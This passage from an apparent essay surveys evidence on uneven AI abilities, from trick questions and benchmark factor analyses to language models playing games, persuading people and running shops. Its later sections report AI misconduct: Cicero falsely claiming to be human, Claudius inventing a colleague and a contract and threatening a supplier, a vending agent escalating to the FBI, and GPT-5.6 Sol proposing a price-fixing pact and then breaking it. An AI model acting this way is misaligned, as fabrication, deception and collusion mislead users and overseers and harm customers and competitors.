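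Numbers may be especially distracting. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't be carried out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request also included figures that suggested a calculation. The more figures a request contained, the less often the models objected to it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues had rewritten and selected the requests to make a model fail, so the low scores are partly by design.

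Wu and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the models have the knowledge but the form of the request suppresses it. To test this, they took requests that four models had gone along with despite a trap in them, and rephrased them. When they pointed out the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the story, all four models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers retested only cases in which the model had noticed the problem in its first answer and carried on anyway. We would expect it to still know about the problem when asked again. They didn't retest cases where the model never mentioned the problem, which are the ones where the knowledge might really be missing. But the experiment does show that a model can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised the impossibility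 and did as the user asked in 44% of all its answers. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally did something similar with the car wash, recommending a walk and adding that the owner could drive through the wash bay on arrival.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. The knowledge has some effect on the answer, as the coffee comparison shows, but often too little to change it. Jo's "task" step would then work by putting the neglected fact into the text the model is continuing, where it has more influence. This account explains less well why models kept respecting constraints that Li and colleagues had removed, since a pull towards the obvious answer should have helped them there. Perhaps their training made them avoid the obvious answer when a question looks like a trap, which helps on tests consisting entirely of traps.

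None of this explains why training left the weakness in place. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that models improve fastest where software can check their answers.

### Would people say "walk"?

The question is a little odd because people don't normally ask whether to drive to a car wash. A listener might assume the speaker has some reason to consider walking, such as the car already being there. Opper AI had a polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. More than a quarter didn't, which is a surprisingly high share for a question that is supposed to separate people from machines. Some of them may have clicked through without reading, but many chatbot users also read carelessly.

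People also make errors of this kind when they take a question seriously. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs ten cents, although they could easily work out that this would make the total $1.20. The psychologist Shane Frederick gave this question and two similar ones to more than 3,000 people, most of them students, and reported in 2005 that only 17% got all three right and a third got none. Those who answered wrongly knew the arithmetic they needed but didn't check the answer that came to mind.

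Human error can't explain the whole pattern, though. On the pairs that Li and colleagues wrote, trained raters chose the constraint-respecting option 96% of the time when the constraint applied and 10% of the time when it didn't. Of the models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two situations apart as well as they did. The comparison favours people, since the researchers kept only pairs on which the raters mostly agreed, but it shows that people can answer such questions without assuming that a constraint always applies. Now that the best models do about as well as paid raters and much better than careless ones, the car wash question is still good evidence that a model can have a fact and give it too little weight, but not that models in general lack common sense.

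### Good definitions and bad examples

The car wash question requires a particular fact. A related problem is whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues studied this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They argue that a short exam can show that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, and a good set of questions covers all of them. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, it might pass the exam without understanding the concept.

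"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify something as an example of the concept or not, write an example, or edit one. After a correct definition, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The classification rate is scaled so that guessing would score 1, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

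Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes the same split in arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals, using 9.9 and 9.11 as a worked example and finding 9.9 larger. When asked directly which was larger, it chose 9.11. Zhang attributes this to how language models are built. Training to predict the next word teaches a model to write good explanations and to produce plausible answers, but nothing makes the model use the explanation when it answers. On this view, making models bigger won't solve the problem, and having them write out the steps only works around it.

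The word "only" seems unfair. People also multiply large numbers on paper to get around the limits of mental arithmetic, and nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication. Zhang excludes models that use outside tools or explicit reasoning steps, and these include most of the systems that now do well in mathematics.

Mancoridis and colleagues' argument has a different weakness. It assumes that people who can define a concept can generally use it, but game theory students may define a concept correctly and still misapply it in an exam. The models tested are also old now. GPT-4o's poem is harder to dismiss, because the model rejected its own answer, whereas a student who can recognise a rhyme can usually supply one.

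### Planets and sliding tiles

Researchers can control what a model has seen by training a small one from scratch. Keyon Vafa, who also led the study of Manhattan taxi rides, and his colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict almost perfectly where a planet would go next.

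The researchers then checked whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. They gave the model a little extra training to predict forces instead of positions, reasoning that a model that had been using Newton's law would adapt quickly. The model's predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different, nonsensical formula for each set of solar systems. The model had apparently learned many local rules that worked for orbits but didn't carry over to forces.

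But a model can predict orbits without knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary motion accurately decades before Newton explained it, and Kepler clearly understood something about orbits. The extra training also shows only what the model tends to reuse for a new task, and the model may have learned more than that. So the experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the deeper law, but weaker evidence about what the model had learned instead.

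In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, the journalist Aatish Bhatia (2026) built an even simpler case from the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He used an algorithm to solve a million random boards and trained a small language model to imitate the solutions. He wrote each starting board as a row of 16 symbols, followed by the moves that solve it.

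The model matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed on two. It couldn't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

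Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million of them would probably include none. In a sense, the model had still seen the easy board in every game, since each solution passes through a position one move from the end. But it had met that position only after a long series of moves, never as a starting board. It could finish the puzzle from there if it had played the earlier moves, but it couldn't recognise the same position at the start of a game.

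This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, and the same objection applies, that a few thousand easy boards in the training data would probably have fixed the problem. Bhatia's model was also trained only on these puzzles, while a large language model has been trained on explanations of them and of much else. His experiment shows how an absurd gap can exist alongside near-perfect skill, but not how many such gaps a large model has.

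### What a failure says about understanding

Cases like these don't by themselves show that a model lacks an ability entirely. Abilities such as tracking other people's beliefs vary a good deal among humans, and a person with less of one still has some. Keller and Eisenmann object to the all-or-nothing thinking that people often apply to such cases, as when they conclude that a model doesn't understand rhyme because anyone who did would have supplied a word that rhymes.

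They also argue that training a system only to predict the next word doesn't prevent it from learning something deeper. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. Researchers have found more than word association inside language models. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced an intermediate step in which it identified Texas before arriving at Austin. Models also pick out possible rhymes before they start writing a line of verse, which suggests they have at least some grasp of rhyme.

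Mancoridis and colleagues' reasoning supports Keller and Eisenmann here, perhaps unintentionally. If models don't go wrong in the ways people do, neither passing an exam nor failing a question is good evidence of whether a model understands. A person who says to walk to the car wash either misheard the question or is badly confused about car washes. Neither has to be true of a model, since a slightly different prompt may get it to answer correctly.

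Keller and Eisenmann's defence works best against the claim that models understand nothing. It is less useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, because partial understanding can fail in places nobody thought to check. Bhatia's model could solve almost any board of the 15 puzzle, but it didn't understand the puzzle by the strict standard that understanding must carry over to unfamiliar cases. Sonnet 4.5 understood car washes better, since a single follow-up question was usually enough, though somebody had to know to ask it.

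## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Bhatia's model could do only one thing, so it can't show whether skill at one task tends to come with skill at others. Answering that question requires testing many models on many tasks. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. If language models follow the same pattern, a model that plans brilliantly but lacks common sense should be rare.

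The usual measure of whether two abilities rise together is the correlation, r. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. When all the tests in a large set correlate with one another, statisticians can often summarise the scores with a general factor, a single dimension that explains much of the difference between test-takers.

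### Three factors or one?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, looked for such factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension (which accounted for 33% of the differences between models), the basic skill of predicting the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%).

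Common-sense and mathematics tests fell under different factors. The comprehension factor included HellaSwag, in which models choose how a scene continues, and another test that the researchers classed as common-sense reasoning. School maths problems fell under the reasoning factor. The two factors correlated at 0.51, so models that reasoned well usually comprehended well too, but the correlation was weak enough to allow many exceptions.

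The sample was small, and none of the models was newer than the beginning of 2023. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the three factors fitted the data less well than social scientists normally accept. However, a second statistical method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. It started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and removed near-copies to leave 591. Across 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, every correlation was positive and the average was 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in the models' scores. In people, the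 average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences.

By this measure, the abilities of language models are more closely linked than ours. This is partly because the tests were long and models don't get tired, so chance had less effect on their scores. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a good human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial reasoning. And many of the 591 models were probably still variants of a few popular ones, whose scores would tend to move together. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor is intelligence or instead reflects how much the models have learned.

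The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors mainly to the data, because each study used a different population of models and a set of tests too limited to represent all mental tasks.

### The problem of release dates

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses newer and harder tests. It analyses models' scores on the benchmarks created since 2023, out of the 39 in Epoch's index of general capability. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, which was about half. SimpleBench, which asks trick questions about everyday situations, and Balrog, in which models play games, had equal weight in that sum. This suggests that common sense and something like strategy have risen together, although equal weights don't show how strongly the two correlate.

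A second, much weaker dimension separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but poor at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the results of similar models, which may make the pattern look clearer than it is.

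In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between two tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. But Epoch AI warns that these correlations are higher when the models come from many different years. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on different tests would correlate even if developers had improved each ability separately.

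Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the correlation between models' scores their release dates explain. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. Krakauer then subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, and the share fell to 77%. So a model that scored higher than its release date predicted on one benchmark tended to do so on the others too.

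Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the differences among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. A real decline would be important, but the second figure comes from just four models.

His evidence for specialised abilities beneath the general factor is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the general component, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which could suggest that models stronger in one area tend to be weaker in another. But the five benchmarks counted almost equally towards that component, so what remained of each model's scores had to add up to roughly zero. That constraint alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25.

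### How rare would a brilliant fool be?

Suppose that strategy and common-sense scores have a correlation of r across models and that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Consider a model that scores three standard deviations above average in strategy. Only about one model in 740 would score that high. We can calculate in four steps the chance that this model's common sense is below average.

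1. Measure both abilities in standard deviations from the average model, so that average is 0 and this model's strategy score is 3.
2. The best prediction of its common sense is 3r. With r = 0.5, that is 1.5.
3. Actual scores scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). With r = 0.5, that is about 0.87.
4. Below-average common sense means a score below 0, which is 1.5 / 0.87, or about 1.73, of these standard deviations below the prediction. In a normal distribution, about 4% of cases fall that low.

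With r = 0.8, the predicted score is 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A score below zero is four standard deviations below the prediction and has a chance of about 3 in 100,000.

For a rough idea of realistic values, school maths can stand in for strategy, though it involves no opponent.

| Correlation | Source of the value | Predicted common sense | Scatter | Chance of below-average common sense |
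|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | School maths and HellaSwag, 29 models (Burnell and colleagues) | 1.50 | 0.87 | 4% |
| 0.58 | School maths and HellaSwag, 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 1.74 | 0.81 | 1.6% |
| 0.69 | School maths and WinoGrande, 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 2.07 | 0.72 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | Chosen for illustration | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.003% |

Burnell and colleagues' data include two such exceptional models, both versions of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They were 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average in reasoning, but only 1.21 and 1.04 above average in comprehension, which is roughly what we would expect from the calculation.

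The same two models show that the bell curve describes the data poorly. If reasoning scores followed it, only about 4% of samples of 29 models would contain even one that was three standard deviations above average. The figure of 3 in 100,000 should not be taken literally, because the assumption of normality matters most at the far ends of a distribution.

The calculation also applies only to a model drawn from the same population as the models studied. KataGo is far better at Go than any person and can't answer a question about ice cubes, but a study of language models wouldn't include it. If the sample included enough programs like KataGo, the correlation would be much lower. A system built purely for strategy also wouldn't be a random draw from existing chatbots.

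### Rising in step without catching up

"Below average" in this calculation means below the average model, which may be well above or well below people. For example, three successive models might score 70, 80 and 90 on a strategy test where people score 50, and 30, 40 and 50 on a common-sense test where people score 90. The correlation between the two abilities is 1, so a model that is above the model average in strategy has no chance of being below it in common sense. Yet all three models plan better than people and have far less common sense.

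This is possible because the calculation doesn't use human scores. A correlation depends only on how far each model is from the average of the models, so adding 40 points to every common-sense score would leave the correlation unchanged but bring the best of the three models up to the human level. A strong general factor therefore means that a better model will probably be better at most things, but it can't show whether the best model matches an ordinary adult at any of them.

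*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that compares models with people. The nine researchers, all at Google DeepMind, include Ryan Burnell, who led the study of 29 models. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. They cap the result at 3 in either direction so that one very large gap doesn't dominate the measure. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. It is 0 for a model whose result is the same on every task, however far above or below the human average that is.

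They work through it with two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics, relative to people | Visual puzzles, relative to people | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

Both abilities improved from one model to the next, and the profile became smoother because the weaker ability improved more. Morris and colleagues use this only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to show whether the profiles of Google's models are becoming smoother in general.

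The result also depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. The mathematics scores come from the AIME, an invitation-only contest for strong American high-school students. Against average adults, Gemini's lead would be far larger and would probably reach the cap.

The cap makes the index less useful for studying superhuman strategists because it can hide further gains in strategic ability. A model that is three standard deviations better than people at strategy and one standard deviation worse at common sense has an index of 2. If its lead in strategy grew to ten standard deviations, its index would still be 2. Because the index measures only spread, a model can also have a high index without being worse than people at anything.

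Someone also has to decide which abilities to include. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their choice on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human mental ability into broad types such as reasoning, knowledge and memory. According to Krakauer, they defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Because this definition requires versatility, a system that excels at mathematics but has no understanding of how objects behave shouldn't meet it.

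Morris and colleagues see the appeal of such a list of human abilities, which is short, readable and based on research. But they point out that it may leave out skills only machines have, and that researchers still need to show that good scores on tests of these abilities predict good work in practice.

### Why some abilities get ahead

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, performance on all sorts of tasks depends on one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers have the money to work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming with tools and its models didn't become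 outstanding at advanced maths as a result.

In the deep world, common sense should improve along with everything else, but in the contingent world it improves only if somebody works on it. Some kinds of that work are much easier than others.

Andrej Karpathy attributes AI's uneven progress to differences in how easily results can be checked. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Software can repeat this without a person reading the answers, so the method suits mathematics and programming. According to The Decoder, writing and consulting have no clean measure of success, so gains there have been smaller and harder to measure.

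The account suggests that strategy will often get ahead of common sense. A win at chess, or at any contest with clear rules, is as easy to check as a proof. A common-sense question, such as one about a car wash, also has a checkable answer, but someone has to think of the question first, and there are endlessly many such questions. It is even harder to write a program that checks whether an agent cleared old files off a computer the way the computer's owner would have wanted.

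Karpathy also thinks that part of the apparent unevenness comes from people accurately describing different products. Those who try a free voice assistant see it get silly questions wrong, while those who pay for the best coding agent see it reorganise a large program in an hour.

The other common explanation is that models learn mostly from text, and text leaves out what everyone knows. People write at length about tax law and quantum mechanics, but they have little reason to write that a car stays in the driveway when its owner walks off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that people learn quite differently, by acting on the world, following their curiosity and caring about what happens. She accepts that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, but thinks models' strange errors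 show that any internal picture of the world they have isn't like ours.

This explanation only partly fits the car wash experiments, because the models had learned the relevant fact and used it when someone asked the right question. Text may fail to teach models to recall such facts without being prompted, since writers who recall them usually record only their conclusions. The explanation is more convincing for clocks and parked cars, though leading models now also learn from images and still do badly at some visual tasks.

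### Against a single scale

Some philosophers think the search for a general level of machine intelligence is a mistake. Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that greatly exceeds people in some ways and falls well short of them in others, and she counts today's chatbots among them. She warns that superhuman systems may catch us off guard if we wait for AI to roughly match a normal person at everything first, as many people expect it to.

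Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree and go further. They note that many autistic people object to the idea of the "savant", and they prefer to call AI a "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar" kind that works like ours. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally reasonable, would give a very different result.

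They conclude that if abilities come in unfamiliar combinations, neither a high score on an IQ test nor an absurd mistake is enough to show whether a machine is capable in general. People fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a being that didn't, but we don't conclude from this that people are unintelligent.

Part of their case is doubtful. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information if abilities correlate weakly, and they follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in thinking that human abilities do. Most of the evidence is against Gardner on this point, and the correlations among language models are higher still. But their argument about weighting would hold even if all the correlations were perfect. The three imaginary models with too little common sense would rank in the same order under any sensible weighting, while a person could rank above or below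 them all, depending on how much common sense counted.

Mitchell's view seems to conflict more directly with the statistics. She writes in The Yale Review that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. Ilić and Gignac found almost the opposite, but they compared whole models with one another, while Mitchell is describing how a single model's performance varies from task to task.

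Her example is a school maths problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that models did much worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. If the extra detail confused every model to a similar degree, the better models would still score higher both with and without it, and scores on the two versions would be highly correlated. We could then predict which model would do best, but not whether it would solve the kiwi problem.

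The best defence of a single scale is that it claims less than its critics suppose. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its field. It also found that a model's overall index predicted its scores on individual benchmarks very well, which wouldn't happen if the index were meaningless. The choice of benchmarks is debatable, but so is the basket of goods behind a consumer price index, which is still worth having. An index also outlasts its individual tests, each of which stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right.

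Even for comparing models, Epoch AI's index is better at ranking them than at measuring how far apart they are. In *General capability*, a forum post from August 2026, Gregory Lewis points out that someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The spacing of scores on the index, like that of IQ scores, depends on the assumptions behind it, so a ten-point gain needn't mean the same thing at different levels.

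People are harder to place on the scale than models. Models rank in mostly the same order from one test to the next, but where people rank among them often changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two standard deviations above strong maths students, but on visual puzzles it scored one below ordinary people, so a single number can't describe its ability relative to people.

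## How do language models fare when they must plan and compete?

School maths is a poor test of strategy because it involves no opponent. Language models now face opponents in board games, arguments, price wars and simulated nuclear crises. Some of these contests also give a model many chances to make silly mistakes, so they can show whether failures of strategy and common sense occur together.

### Diplomacy, poker and chess

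Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so anyone can break a promise. Cicero, an AI system Meta announced in 2022, played the full game, including the negotiation. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had entered more than one game. That is very good but not superhuman, and Meta's researchers claimed only "human-level play". *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that earlier programs had reached superhuman strength in versions of the game without communication.

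Cicero also once answered a personal question as if it were human. A technical fault had taken it out of a game for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Its language model had learned from people's messages and apparently lacked any link between the question and the fact that Cicero was a program. This looks like missing knowledge, but it didn't harm Cicero's strategy, because a separate program chose the moves.

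Libratus and Pluribus, which beat leading professionals in 2017 and 2019, can fairly be called superhuman at poker. But both were specialised programs, and neither contained a language model.

General language models have been much weaker at chess. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle site held a tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 won, beating Grok 4 four games to none in the final, but one of its earlier opponents, Kimi K2, kept proposing illegal moves. When a player loses track of where the pieces are, its strategy fails too. Newer models are probably better, but beating other models doesn't show how they would do against strong human players.

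Simpler games reveal more about models' habits than about their strength. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 such decisions in 2025. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating with opponents that took advantage of them. The rules are too simple for misunderstanding to explain this, but OpenAI's models may have been pursuing something other than the highest score, such as being agreeable.

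### Arguing with champions

The best case for calling language models superhuman is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people over 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a leading model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model.

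The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, while the AI shifted them by about 13. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they did only about a point better, a difference that could have been due to chance.

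The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 under the restrictions. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

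The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more, which is weak evidence that it was the better strategist. The researchers had even chosen its general approach, instructing it to provide information because earlier work had found that most effective. Still, speed is a real advantage in any typed conversation.

Claude Opus 4.6 also beat professional fundraisers. Volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. Neither had a detectable effect on donations four and a half months later, and the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

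It is therefore fair to call the AI's persuasion "superhuman" compared with that of champion debaters and charity canvassers, in typed conversations with strangers who had signed up to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced negotiators or politicians, and trusted friends may be more persuasive than any of them. The experiments also provide little evidence about common sense. A model might make a false claim because it lacks knowledge or because it puts persuasion ahead of accuracy, but the volunteers mostly couldn't tell false claims from true ones, so false claims made the AI almost no less persuasive.

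### The shopkeeper that gave things away

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. They told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, email wholesalers and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesalers.

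Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius offered prices without checking what the cubes cost. According to Anthropic, its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes, which it then priced below what it had paid.

| What Claudius did | Most likely cause |
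|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Knowledge not applied: it knew what profit was but didn't look up the cost |
| Said it would keep a request in mind when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a drink available online for $15 | Knowledge not applied |
| Charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out | Knowledge not applied, although a reminder should have helped |
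| Gave employees a 25% discount when they made up nearly all its customers | Something else pursued: pleasing the customer |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Knowledge absent, with an invention in its place |
| Promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie | Situation misread |

The discounts are the most puzzling. When an employee questioned them, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Since the employee's question had no lasting effect, Claudius may have been pursuing a different goal. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too eager to agree to requests. But Claudius also couldn't keep the shop's whole history in memory, so it may have lost track of its decision.

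On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee said that she didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting in which security told it that everything had been a prank, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was really using Slack, which might have contributed but doesn't explain why it promised to wear a blazer.

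The model's strategy and common sense both failed in this first phase. Passing up an $85 profit on a few cans of drink was bad business, and a child would have noticed the mistake.

### Checklists and onions

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The "task" step helped Claude with the car wash in a similar way.

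Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, another copy of the same model, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash had most of Claudius's blind spots, so it was ill-suited to correcting them.

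It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions during the same period, and customers were getting bored of asking for discounts.

People still found other ways to trick Claudius. One employee talked it and Cash into a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. The agents either didn't know the law or didn't think of it, but most human shopkeepers wouldn't know it, so the mistake shows little lack of common sense. Claudius did worse when it received a report of shoplifting. It wanted to message the unknown thieves to demand payment, then offered the person who had reported them a job as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It probably had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it.

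In another case, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence, then confused naming the executive with electing one and announced that a staff member named Mihir had won the job. This misreading was also a strategic weakness, because anyone could exploit it. Like KataGo, Claudius did well in ordinary dealings but was still easy to beat for people who looked for its weak points.

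### A simulated year of vending

A simulation makes it easier to compare models, because each gets the same business. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in early 2025, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run. In the original tests, according to Steel.dev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed after it misunderstood a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that it had closed the business, saw the $2 daily fee continue, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Everything it did after that mistake made sense only if the business had closed. The breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its history.

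Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to Vending-Bench, which simulates a full year, adds suppliers that may try to cheat the model, and averages results over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500 when it came out in November 2025. Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in July 2026, according to TechFeed.

Neither figure shows superhuman ability. In the original version, the human comparison was a single volunteer who spent about five hours on the task and finished with $844, less than the average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One amateur is a poor sample of people who run businesses. For the second version, Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, more than five times Opus 5's final balance. The models now avoid collapse much more reliably, but they apparently still earn far less than they could.

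The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, comes closer to testing strategy because several models run rival vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in July 2026. They used human pseudonyms, but each knew that its rivals were AIs. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

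The move was clever because Sol undercut everyone else by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. Betrayal can provoke retaliation over a whole year, but Sol still came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) appears to report Opus 5's score from running a machine alone as its score against the others, which makes Opus 5 look like the winner.

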